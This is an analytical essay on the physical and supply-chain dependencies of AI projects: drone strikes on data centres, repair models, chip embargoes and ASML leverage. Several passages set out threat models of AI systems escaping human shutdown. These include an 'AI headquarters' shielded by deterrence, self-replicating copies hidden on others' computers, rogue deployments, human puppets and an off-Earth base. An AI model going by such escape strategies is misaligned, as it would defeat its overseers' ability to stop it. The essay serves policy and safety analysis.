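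By 10 November Yandex had restored access to 97.16 per cent of the data that customers kept in its cloud. It had permanently lost the other 2.84 per cent, which Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used the company's backup tools lost nothing. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reported on 2 December that Yandex had restored access to 99.99 per cent of the files on Disk, its file storage service.

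Accounts conflict on whether the strikes damaged the supercomputers. Four specialists interviewed shortly afterwards were convinced that fire and smoke had seriously damaged Yandex's computing capacity. They thought that cleaning the machines could take months and that replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years. But on 26 October Yandex announced that all three supercomputers had escaped damage and that it had moved them to new sites (Meduza, *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site*, 2026). The specialists had inferred the damage partly from how the buildings were cooled. Yandex could inspect the machines directly, but it also had an incentive to reassure customers and investors.

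Even by Yandex's own account, the Ukrainian strikes put all three supercomputers out of use for at least two weeks, and they were still offline when it announced the move (The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026)). Even undamaged chips are of no use to a project until it has a building with enough power and cooling to run them.

Yandex's move is a partial exception to the Council on Foreign Relations' point that data centres are hard to defend because they can't be moved. A company can still move the racks to another building. Yandex could do this in stages because its supercomputers worked independently of one another. A company with tens of thousands of chips in one connected cluster would find it much harder and would need an equally large site ready.

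Sberbank may have avoided disruption simply because the strike on the Balakovo site had little to interrupt. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the site as still under construction, and Russian state media had reported that its supercomputer was due to start work in 2027. Some Russian commentators concluded instead that Sberbank had protected its data centres better than Yandex had. Russia's digital development ministry said the same week that it was discussing with the military how to protect data centres.

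### Cloud sites and AI training sites

Most of the data centres attacked in 2026 were ordinary cloud, hosting or telecoms sites, which store data and run services for many customers. An AI training site uses thousands of chips together on one job, as Meta did with about 32,000 GPUs. An attack affects these two uses differently, though some buildings do both, including two of the Yandex sites.

Cloud customers may have data that exists nowhere else, and Amazon and Yandex have both permanently lost some of it. The most valuable data in an AI project is usually the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A project can copy the weights onto a modest number of drives and keep them in several countries. It can do the same with saved versions of an unfinished model, so that an attack would destroy only the work done since the last copy. A strike is therefore unlikely to erase an AI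 model whose developer keeps such copies.

A project can't keep backup copies of its chips. A cloud service can often move to spare servers elsewhere, as Datagroup's services did, but a large training job needs thousands of fast chips with fast connections between them, and few companies leave that many idle. Answering users' questions with a finished model is harder to move than a typical cloud service but easier than training, because separate groups of chips can each run a copy.

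How much an attack matters depends on what the project wants to keep. A company that loses its largest training site might still sell access to its existing models but have to stop work on the next one. A group of AI systems acting against human wishes might need only their model weights and a few racks of servers to survive, though they could do far less with so little hardware.

None of the 2026 strikes clearly destroyed a large AI training cluster. They are good evidence that drones can close large data centres, but we can't infer from them how long a leading AI company would take to replace one of its main training sites. Kaluga's 63 megawatts is only about a thirtieth of the capacity OpenAI had across its data centres at the end of 2025.

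### Repair under repeated attack

Yandex and Amazon each faced a few strikes. In a longer campaign, the number of sites that stay open depends as much on how quickly sites are repaired as on the attacks. Suppose an enemy makes 40 attacks a year on a project with 20 sites, and each attack has a 25 per cent chance of disabling a site. The enemy then disables ten sites a year on average, and if each repair takes six months, about five sites are down at any time.

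With a attacks a year, a probability p that each one succeeds and a repair time of R years:

sites down = a × p × R

The number of closed sites can't exceed the number the project has. Because the formula multiplies its three terms, doubling the repair time does as much harm as doubling the number of attacks. If an embargo on parts stretches repairs from six months to two years, the formula gives 40 × 0.25 × 2 = 20, so every site ends up closed even though the enemy's attacks are no more frequent or accurate.

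The formula assumes that the enemy always picks a working site. If it instead spreads its attacks evenly over all 20, it wastes some of them on sites that are already closed. With x standing for a × p × R, the number down is then 20x/(20 + x):

| Repair time | Down if the enemy attacks only working sites | Down if it attacks sites at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 2.2 |
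| 6 months | 5 | 4 |
| 1 year | 10 | 6.7 |
| 2 years | 20 | 10 |

Even in the milder version, the embargo leaves the project with half of its sites instead of four-fifths.

After six months of attacks on working sites, five are down with or without the embargo. From then on, a project with normal supplies reopens sites as fast as the enemy closes others, so the number down stays at five. Under the embargo, it reaches ten a year into the attacks and 20 after two years. A stockpile would delay this only briefly. A project with enough parts to rebuild five sites at the normal speed would use them all on the damage from the first six months.

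Suppose the project can carry on with 12 of its 20 sites. Eight can then be down at once, so repairs can take at most 0.8 years, or just under ten months. An embargo could delay repairs beyond that limit even if it would have little effect in peacetime, when only a few per cent of the project's chips fail each year. Supply leverage can therefore reduce a project's chance of passing the defence threshold, provided the attacker can keep attacking.

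Estimates for Yandex show how uncertain repair times can be. Experts cited by the Russian newspaper Kommersant thought that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months. JustMedia.ru (2026), a Russian news site, reported an industry view that full restoration could take until 2028, more than a year after the strikes. If attacks continued at a constant rate, the longer repair time would leave more than twice as many sites closed at once as the shorter one. Sanctions probably account for some of the delay, but neither estimate separates their effect from the time normally needed to rebuild a burnt building. Amazon was under no embargo, yet its sites had also gone more than six months without full repair.

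If the project dispersed the same chips among 40 smaller sites, and each successful attack still closed only one, five closures would remove an eighth of its capacity instead of a quarter. Dispersal suits cloud services and finished models better than training, which slows down when its chips are far apart.

The model leaves out how both sides adapt. An enemy may run out of weapons, and a project may improve its defences after the first strikes, which would lower p. A project could also decide, as Yandex did with its supercomputers, that moving equipment is quicker than repairing the building around it.

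### An "AI headquarters" safe from shutdown

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers how AI systems acting against human wishes might protect themselves. He asks what would happen if many AIs, each about as capable as a skilled human, worked together to fight people, setting aside why they would want to.

He starts by assuming that training the first such system takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the two gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time, so the computing power that trained the system could run several hundred million copies for a year. These assumptions come from an older forecast, but Chan and colleagues more recently estimated that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, which has a similar implication. By that estimate, a thousandth of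 OpenAI's computing power could run 20,000.

Karnofsky accepts that people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are, and that this would be a serious problem for the AIs. He concludes that the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property they controlled where they could run servers, do research and build equipment without risk of shutdown. He thinks they could obtain one with the help of human allies, possibly including a government.

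An AI headquarters would at first depend on people not recognising the danger. Later, Karnofsky argues, it could have enough destructive power and enough human allies that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many relatively small countries today. At that stage the AIs would only need to make an attack look worse than leaving them alone, even if they could not win a war. He adds that they might spread across several headquarters so that they would survive losing one.

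The comparison with small countries is weaker for data centres than for governments. Iran struck data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, both small countries with a powerful ally in the United States. A country can survive the loss of such buildings, but a headquarters that consisted mainly of servers might not, unless it had copies and working chips elsewhere.

Small countries also have advantages that an AI headquarters might lack. Other states recognise their borders, allies have promised to defend some of them, and an attack on their cities would kill civilians. An attacker might have fewer scruples about attacking a building full of machines, unless human allies lived there. A host government with nuclear weapons could also deter attackers much more strongly than anything the AIs had built themselves.

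Karnofsky also relies on people being unsure how dangerous the headquarters is, but this uncertainty can undermine deterrence, because people who don't know that it can hurt them have no reason to fear its retaliation. Once they know, some may leave it alone, while others may decide to attack before it grows stronger. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal that states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects, depends on acting before a project grows too strong. Deterrence would be most reliable for a headquarters that became dangerous before anyone noticed, which would be harder if it needed a large site, a lot of electricity and regular deliveries.

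If deterrence failed even once, the headquarters would need replacement chips, transformers and cooling equipment. As long as people made these parts, they could refuse to deliver them.

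## Whether passing one threshold implies passing the others

A project can pass the defence threshold without passing the survival threshold. Karnofsky's AI headquarters, for example, might deter every attacker but still close because nobody would sell it an electrical transformer. Many people would expect a project to manage without suppliers first, then grow, and finally become strong enough to defend itself. If projects always passed the thresholds in that order, any project that could withstand an attack could also survive a cutoff.

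### What follows from what

Physical growth entails survival if it can continue indefinitely. A growing fleet of machines can replace everything that wears out, so the AI systems can keep running. They count as surviving even if, after twenty years, they no longer use any of the original chips.

This holds only under three conditions:

- The cutoff has to be the same in both cases. A project that can expand without imported chips may still stop within days if it loses grid electricity.
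- The growth has to include every kind of equipment that the AI systems need. A project that makes plenty of robots but no pumps will lose its cooling.
- Production has to begin before stocks run out. A project that could make its own generators in eighteen months will not get that far on two days of diesel.

Growth that depends on a stockpile is a weaker guarantee of survival. The fleet that relied on stored parts grew for about six years and then shrank, so its growth showed only that it could survive for those six years.

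Software growth does not imply survival, because researchers can keep finding better methods until the generators stop. More efficient software needs less electricity for the same work, but its efficiency improves too slowly to help in an emergency. If efficiency doubles every six months and the project reduces its power use to match, two days of diesel last about eleven minutes longer.

None of the other thresholds guarantees another either:

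| A project can pass | Without passing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Software growth | A few racks keep a finished model running, with no chips to spare for experiments |
| Survival | Physical growth | A company under a chip embargo keeps its old chips but can't add any |
| Survival | Defence | Yandex ran its supercomputers for four years under sanctions, then lost the use of them within four days of drone strikes |
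| Software growth | Survival | A laboratory improves its methods until its diesel runs out |
| Software growth | Physical growth or defence | A laboratory improves its methods for years, on the same chips, in an unguarded building |
| Physical growth | Software growth | Factories keep adding chips, all of which run the same finished model |
| Physical growth | Defence | Robots fill an undefended valley with factories |
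| Defence | Survival | A nuclear-armed state guards a data centre that runs on imported gas |
| Defence | Growth of either kind | An army guards a data centre that can't get more chips and uses all it has to run a finished model |

Nuclear weapons make the gap between growth and defence especially wide. The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't simply dictate to North Korea because it might respond with a nuclear attack. A small project protected by a similar threat could pass the defence threshold with no industry of its own, but a large industry gives no protection until someone uses it to make weapons.

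Self-sufficiency can even make defence harder, because a project that makes everything itself has to guard mines, power plants and chip factories as well as data centres. It does remove the risk of losing supplies from abroad. An attacker can stop a data centre that runs on imported gas by bombing the pipeline, perhaps hundreds of kilometres away.

### Four projects under the same test

Suppose that outsiders stop supplying four projects for five years, and that the possible attacker is a foreign state with long-range missiles and drones.

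A state programme in a nuclear-armed country might run a guarded site on imported chips but get its electricity, spare parts and technicians at home. At the failure rates estimated from Meta's training jobs, between 62 and 85 per cent of its chips would still work after five years. Its researchers could keep improving the software, but the programme would stop adding chips once the last deliveries arrived.

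Nuclear weapons deter an invasion better than they deter drones or sabotage, because few attackers would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a burnt data centre. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, struck three of Yandex's data centres even though Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. A foreign state would still have good reason not to fire missiles at a data centre in a nuclear-armed country in peacetime.

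An AI project could have its own mines, chip factories and power plants in a valley, with robots doing all the work. If its robot fleet grows by 35 per cent a year, as in the earlier example, it reaches 4.5 times its original size in five years. The project passes the survival and growth thresholds but not the military one, because it has no air defences and no protector.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a LessWrong essay, argues that people would see a conventional robot industry and attack it before it was complete. The essay describes an AI that secretly takes control of one country through human puppets and then builds such an industry in about a year. The AI could build underground, but then it couldn't use sunlight for power. The AI would also have to hide an industry growing towards the size of the world economy.

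Growth would help the valley recover from a small attack. An enemy who struck once a year would have to destroy about 26 per cent of the machines each time to stop the fleet from growing. With everything in one valley, an air force could probably destroy much more than that. If it hit the only chip factory, chip production would stop however many other machines survived.

A group of AI systems acting against human wishes could copy itself onto thousands of computers without the owners' knowledge. The owners would pay for the electricity and replace broken parts, so outsiders would have to find the copies before they could deliberately cut them off.

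If outsiders found and deleted half of the copies every month, only about one of 1,000 copies would be left after ten months. But if each surviving copy made one new copy a month, the total would stay at 1,000. Both results assume that finding one copy doesn't make the others easier to find. If all the copies communicated in the same unusual way, investigators might find nearly all of them at once.

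This would have been difficult for AI systems in early 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded that they could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make it highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so both findings may understate what models could do by the end of the year.

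Outsiders who couldn't find the AI's copies would have only drastic ways to attack them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, considers three possible weapons against an AI spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. The pulse would damage electronics over a wide area, and the shutdown would disrupt nearly every business and government. Attackers might hold back to avoid harming their own countries, even if the AI had threatened nobody.

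Hiding would not let the copies mine quartz or build power plants. They could probably do little software research either, because scattered computers are poorly suited to training.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) proposes that an advanced AI could depend less on people by building an industrial base in space. The base would at first import precision components, specialised tools and replacement parts from Earth. Potapov uses Mars as an example because it has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and many metals, and thinks the base might become independent over several decades to a century.

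A Mars base with only two years' worth of replacement parts can't survive five years without deliveries. Distance protects it from drones and ordinary missiles, though not from a state that can send a weapon to Mars. Good launch opportunities from Earth to Mars come about every 26 months, and the journey usually takes more than half a year, so the base would have plenty of warning of an attack but would have to wait just as long for its own deliveries.

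Potapov expects the chance of a human shutdown to fall towards zero as the base becomes less dependent on Earth. Distance makes the base harder to attack from the day it opens, but until it can make its own parts, perhaps decades later, people could still close it by no longer launching supplies.

| Project | Survives five years | Software growth | Physical growth | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
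| Guarded site with foreign chips | Yes | Yes, but slower | No | Probably, in peacetime |
| Robot economy in a valley | Yes | Yes, if some chips do research | Yes | No |
| AI copies on other people's computers | Only if outsiders miss some | Probably little | No | Only while hidden |
| Off-Earth base with two years of parts | No | For about two years | For two years at most | Yes, against most states |

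No single order of thresholds fits all three cases. The guarded site can defend itself in peacetime but can't add chips. The valley can add chips and withstand a long cutoff, but it can't defend itself. The off-Earth base can withstand most attackers but not a long cutoff.

### Whether very capable AI would pass all three together

A much more capable AI might pass every threshold so quickly that the order made no practical difference.

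On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described how this might happen. He expects AI companies to automate their own research first, then reach superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best people at everything, while most people outside the companies are still doing their jobs much as before. The AIs would hire millions of people, guide them through unfamiliar work by phone, and convert car factories to make robots. The robots would build more factories to make more robots.

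In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, this transformation takes about a year. The estimate started from how fast economies changed during the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making bombers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues guessed that superintelligence could manage the change about five times faster, because the best industrialists already build much faster than ordinary managers. Kokotajlo added that grass can double in a few weeks and algae in a few hours, so a robot economy might eventually double that fast.

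Participants in online discussions have considered a still faster route, in which superintelligent AIs would design microscopic machines that copy themselves and test the designs in thousands of laboratories at once. One participant put the chance that this would take under three months at between 5 and 50 per cent.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had also moved his median forecast for an early step on this path from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that step, an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

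An AI might not need to be independent while building this new industry. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it could use human infrastructure for as long as necessary. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed people. It would not have to wait for a large population either, because a company can run many copies of a model as soon as the model is trained. The website estimates that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025.

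If people keep supplying an AI because they don't recognise the danger, it doesn't yet have to survive without them. But it remains below the survival threshold until its own infrastructure is ready, and anyone who discovers its plan before then can still cut it off.

Cotra sees a more direct link between growth and defence. In Planned Obsolescence, she argues that if AI systems reached supremacy in AI production, meaning that human involvement only reduced output, they would also do better without human help at launching spacecraft, blowing things up and almost any other physical task with a measurable result. She concludes that they could then easily take over the world if they wanted to.

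Her argument is persuasive for that late stage, but an industry could become self-sufficient much earlier. It could grow slowly, with clumsy robots and no weapons, and still pass the physical growth threshold. Even at the later stage, when people would be no help in a war, a project might lose to rivals with equally capable AI and more factories.

*The Industrial Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives reasons to expect a longer gap between software and physical growth. Forethought estimates that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years. Robots also take longer to build more robots than AI takes to improve AI. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers first, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Fully automated factories using current physical technology could then double about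 once a year, and microscopic machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

The rate of doubling largely determines whether growth also provides defence. If a fleet doubles k times a year, an enemy who strikes once a year has to destroy a share of 1 − 2^(−k) to keep it from growing. That share is half the fleet at one doubling a year and 99.98 per cent at one doubling a month, assuming the survivors still include every kind of machine the industry needs. Physical growth would provide much of its own defence at the monthly rate, but not at Forethought's rate for automated factories.

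Kokotajlo's examples don't settle which rate to expect. Converting car factories shows that people can change what a large industry makes within a few years, but those factories already had workers, electricity and suppliers. Grass shows that physics allows rapid copying, but it doesn't show how long it would take to design a machine that copies itself as fast and also makes computer chips.

Even Kokotajlo's timetable leaves outsiders some time to act. A government can disconnect a data centre within a day, and Ukraine struck three of Yandex's sites in four days. A gap of six months between developing superintelligence and building an independent industry would therefore allow time for an attack or a cutoff, provided that outsiders noticed what was happening and agreed on a response before the six months ran out.

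How soon a project passes each threshold also depends on where people have put its AI to work. Cotra gives the example of an AI that could run a power plant but has never been given one to run. A company with the world's best AI but no factories could therefore still depend on suppliers when a state with weaker AI and many automated factories no longer does.

Cotra also expects a period in which nobody can be sure whether AI has become self-sufficient. AI would do most of the research and robots most of the physical work, but people would still do some jobs, and it would be unclear how hard those people were to replace. An AI could also misjudge this and break with its human suppliers too early.

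If superintelligence comes soon and machines can double every few weeks, the time between passing the first threshold and the last may be too short for outsiders to act in. The distinction would then be less useful for planning, but passing one threshold still wouldn't guarantee passing another. The distinction would matter just as much for a company or state programme without superintelligence, which could depend on ASML or a gas supplier for many years.

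### Where a state-backed project ends

A state-backed project is hard to separate from the state, which may own the power company, direct the chip factories and command the air defences. If all of these count as part of the project, its thresholds might be those of the state.

The wider economy creates a similar difficulty even without a state programme. During Cotra and Lee's discussion, the moderator said it was hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from everything else. Making chips requires ores, which somebody has to mine and transport.

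One practical solution is to count anyone who can refuse the project's orders as outside it. If a minister can order a power company to supply the data centre, the company is inside a state programme. The same company is outside a private AI firm's project, because the firm can't compel it. A foreign chipmaker is outside both.

Even with this wide boundary, the project and the state can survive for different lengths of time. Suppose a gas cutoff leaves a country with 80 per cent of the electricity it needs. The government might switch off its AI data centres to keep hospitals, homes and weapons factories running, in which case the state would survive after its AI systems had stopped.

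A state programme's chip stock can also grow at a different rate from the country's total. If the programme has 100,000 chips and private companies in the same country have 900,000, the government could seize half of the private chips. The programme would then have 550,000, or 5.5 times as many as before, while the country's total stayed at one million. The programme could keep growing this way only until the private chips ran out.

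The objection is strongest for defence, because few projects could deter a foreign government without a state behind them. But a state chooses which sites to protect, and may not have enough air defences for all of them. Drones reached Yandex even though Russia's nuclear weapons and army helped to keep the state secure.

The boundary problem also arises for AI systems running secretly inside a company's data centre. They use the company's chips, electricity and guards, so they are as safe from thieves or a foreign army as the company is. But the guards work for the company, and its staff can switch the systems off if they discover them.

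## What a supply cutoff can achieve at each threshold

Once a project has passed the survival threshold, outsiders can't stop its AI systems by refusing to sell to it, but they may still be able to keep it from adding chips.

A supply cutoff affects only the activities that need the missing input, which become impossible, slower or more expensive. A project's different aims depend on different inputs. For example, it needs electricity to keep its chips running, but lithography machines matter only for making more chips. A cutoff that can no longer stop a project may therefore still cap its size, slow it down or win concessions from it.

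### Objections to the argument

Threats complicate the first premise because they can work before anything runs out. *Tech War 2.0* (Teer, 2025) describes how China sharply reduced its exports of critical minerals during 2025 and forced Washington to bargain over technology controls it had treated as non-negotiable. American AI systems kept running throughout.

But the threat worked because American industry couldn't quickly replace the minerals. A project that can make an input itself at a similar price has little reason to make concessions to keep buying it, unless it underestimates its own abilities.

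China has kept the threat in reserve. It suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States for a year from November 2025, then extended the suspension by two months, to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The ban on sales to American military users stayed in force. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports a similar two-month extension for rare earths, which preserved part of a deal between the two countries' presidents. These short extensions let Beijing renew the threat every few weeks.

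The second premise seems to fail for electricity, which a project needs to run, improve and expand. Anyone who controls a project's electricity can pursue every aim through that control alone. Foreign governments rarely have it, though, because the host government or the project itself usually does. For any outsider who controls only some of the inputs, being able to achieve one aim doesn't mean being able to achieve the others.

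Someone who accepts both premises can still doubt that capping a project's size is worth much. Even on the pessimistic estimate given earlier, its software could become ten times as efficient in five years on the same chips. Whether a cap helps depends on what outsiders fear. If they want to stay ahead of a rival state, a cap helps because their own stock of chips keeps growing. If they think AI systems acting against human wishes are already dangerous on their present chips, they need to stop the systems, and a cap would only give them more time to do so. Concessions would be worth little if nobody could trust the systems to keep their promises.

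China's experience under American export controls fits this conclusion. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds that the controls still keep China's total AI computing power well below America's, although Chinese companies have continued to release models close to the best. The controls have limited and slowed Chinese developers but have not stopped them or their progress in hardware.

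### Four kinds of cutoff

Outsiders might want to halt a project's existing systems, stop its hardware from growing, slow its improvement, or offer to resume supplies in exchange for concessions. The thresholds in each row of the table assume that only that input is cut off and that the project owns its chips.

| Cutoff | Halt, before / after survival | Freeze, before / after physical growth | Slow, before / after physical growth | Bargain, before / after physical growth |
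|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip embargo | Over many years, as chips fail / No | Once stored chips run out / No | Yes, including software / Only while its own chips are worse | Strong / Weak |
| Withdrawal of machine servicing | Only if chip factories stop and the old chips then wear out / No | Once the chipmaking machines fail / No | Yes, as chip output falls / Only while its own repairs are worse | Strong if its chips come from those machines / Weak |
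| Power or fuel cutoff | Within minutes or days / No | Yes, if it can't add power plants / No | Yes / Only while its own power costs more | Very strong until it passes survival, then only over expansion / Weak |
| Raw-material embargo | Over years, through missing spare parts / No | Once stocks of materials and parts run out / No | Yes / Only while its own refining costs more | Strong once stocks run low / Weak |

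If a project rents its chips, their owner can halt it as quickly as a power company could.

If a project owns its chips, only cutting its power can halt it before it adapts. A foreign coalition will more often control the other three inputs, and cutting those off is better suited to freezing or slowing a project. These cutoffs also reinforce one another. A chip embargo gives a project a reason to build its own chip factories, and withdrawing machine servicing makes those factories harder to run.

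Passing the software growth threshold changes only part of the table. A chip embargo still slows the project's research but no longer ends it.

Passing the defence threshold changes even less, because suppliers can refuse to sell without using force. But a well-armed state, unlike a private company, could threaten a supplier that refused or break a naval blockade of its fuel imports.

### Whether a leader in AI could outgrow its suppliers

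All of this assumes that a project needs a long time to replace what outsiders withhold, but much better AI might shorten that time. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years, and two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson argues that this would change once AI and robots could do all the work, because a country could then use its output to add more workers. A larger economy would grow faster. He illustrates this with the equation

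Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k is a constant. Suppose two blocs start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and don't trade with each other. By the time the first has grown sixteenfold, the second has grown only 2.7-fold, and the first bloc's share has risen to 90 per cent.

If a country starts with less than half of world output, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could plausibly raise that share above half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

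Davidson then considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient. The United States could not make advanced chips alone without a huge short-term loss, since it would have to rediscover ASML's know-how. He replies that if ending trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also separate from the others gradually, and if output was doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

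That reply depends on everyone losing the same proportion of output. Suppose the United States starts with 60 per cent of world output and loses two thirds of it, while the rest of the world loses a quarter of its own. The American share drops to 40 per cent. How much each side loses depends on which inputs it can replace, and a coalition planning an embargo would cut off the inputs whose loss would hurt its opponent most.

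Davidson worries more that other countries would copy the leader's technology. He concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest only if it made a large, coordinated effort to prevent that copying. He leaves military intervention out of the analysis.

Davidson also considers a single company that acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before a rival catches up with its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital, so the company would have to double its own every month to overtake it, reaching $512 trillion. He originally thought this unlikely, because he expected capital to take about a year to double when AI first matched human workers. He later called it more plausible, because the company might have much better AI than that by the time it started.

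In an exchange with Davidson about the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo defended the stronger claim that, with a long enough head start in AI, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else. They tested this on ASML. Davidson imagined a company that develops very advanced AI first and wants to combine it with ASML's knowledge to make better lithography machines. He thought ASML might demand much of the profit, because it has a monopoly and could wait six months to make a deal with the runner-up.

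Kokotajlo doubted that ASML could hold out. The AI company might steal ASML's data, buy the firm or hire away its employees. It could also pay ASML's suppliers to switch sides, and it could build its own machines in under six months. He added that ASML is close to the best case for Davidson's argument, since most robots and raw materials come from many sellers, who would find it harder to act together.

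Davidson answered that hackers couldn't reach knowledge stored on isolated computers and in people's heads. He added that ASML had built up its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, so a newcomer would need many months even if it worked far more efficiently. But he accepted that superhuman persuasion would weaken ASML's position, and that sabotaging the runner-up would too, because ASML would then have nobody else to sell to. He called the sabotage argument probably Kokotajlo's strongest.

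The disagreement is mostly about time. If copying ASML's machines takes the leader four months and its lead lasts six, ASML has to settle quickly or lose its bargaining power. If copying takes two years, ASML can wait for the rival to catch up. No one has yet produced a commercial copy of an EUV machine, with or without AI, so the evidence favours a longer time for now, but this is weak evidence of how fast a superintelligence could do it.

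Kokotajlo also said his claim applied only if the rest of the world neither attacked nor imposed a very strong embargo. He thought an embargo might fail too, depending on how much industry and raw material the country needed to get started. Even if he is right about ASML acting alone, suppliers might hold back a leader by acting together.

### What weakens supply leverage

Acting together takes time, and buyers can use that time to stock up. The Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to limit sales to China of deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, the generation of lithography before EUV. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, says the Dutch government introduced controls in June but issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. It adds that ASML reportedly sent 21 of the machines to China in October 2023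 and 16 in November, and that China's share of the company's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

The episode also shows that a government may not know what its own companies are doing. The size of the shipments surprised Dutch officials, who revoked some of the licences after Washington complained.

Members of a coalition may also disagree about the cutoff itself. The Dutch government has formally rejected the MATCH Act, the American bill to tighten controls on chipmaking machines, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extremely unwise", and reports that the EU's trade commissioner also has serious concerns. People's Daily is Chinese state media, which has an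 interest in publicising such quarrels. The Dutch object mainly to Washington deciding for them, and they did adopt controls under American pressure in 2023 and 2024.

The damage a defector does depends on whether anyone else sells the same thing. If one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory has enough capacity and resumes sales, the memory embargo ends. If each maker independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding firm in any given year, the chance that all three hold is 73 per cent for one year and about 21 per cent for five. If the memory makers defect but ASML holds firm, the project still can't get EUV machines. A coalition that withholds several indispensable inputs is therefore harder to break than one that relies on several sellers of the same input.

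Suppliers have good reason to defect, because an embargo costs them money. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of sales are at risk if the bill stops the company selling and servicing machines there. guywj's blog post *The Limits of Leverage* argues that losing a leading market could also slow ASML's research, because the company sells its most advanced machines to a handful of markets and improves them by working closely with leading customers.

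An embargo also encourages the buyer to find a substitute, and guywj compares such leverage to a bee sting, which works only once. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Dassen has sales to protect, but his reasoning is sound, because a Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has less reason to accept a worse domestic machine.

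More effort doesn't guarantee success, though, and China was already trying to replace foreign machines before the latest bill. An embargo that makes a project start building its own factories may still be worth imposing if the factories take ten years and the embargo needs to work for only three. But the supplier later loses both the customer and its leverage over the project.

### Trading supplies for access to AI

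Several writers want middle powers to use their place in the AI supply chain to secure access to AI. These are countries such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, which don't build the leading models but supply some of the inputs. The idea became more urgent in June 2026 when, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's semiconductor monopoly doesn't give Europe strategic control* reports that Europeans lost access to Anthropic's most capable models for nearly three weeks.

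The mildest version is an ordinary contract. In February 2026, Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommended that countries offer AI companies specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, favours a similar exchange, in which middle powers build data centres for American companies and get the same access as American customers. According to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he favours dealing with companies instead of Washington because they would lobby to protect their investments if the government later tried to cut an ally off.

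Others would use the threat of a cutoff. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects countries to seek control of scarce inputs, such as minerals or cheap energy, to deter others from cutting off their AI. A post in Forethought's newsletter suggests that middle powers should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States if Washington denies them frontier AI.

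*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that a coalition of middle powers would need about $500 billion over four years and at least 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to build a leading model themselves. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the coalition might have to threaten to cut off supplies of lithography machines and memory, because Washington could block the chips. The threat would have to work only until the coalition had bought and installed the chips, since Washington couldn't easily take them back.

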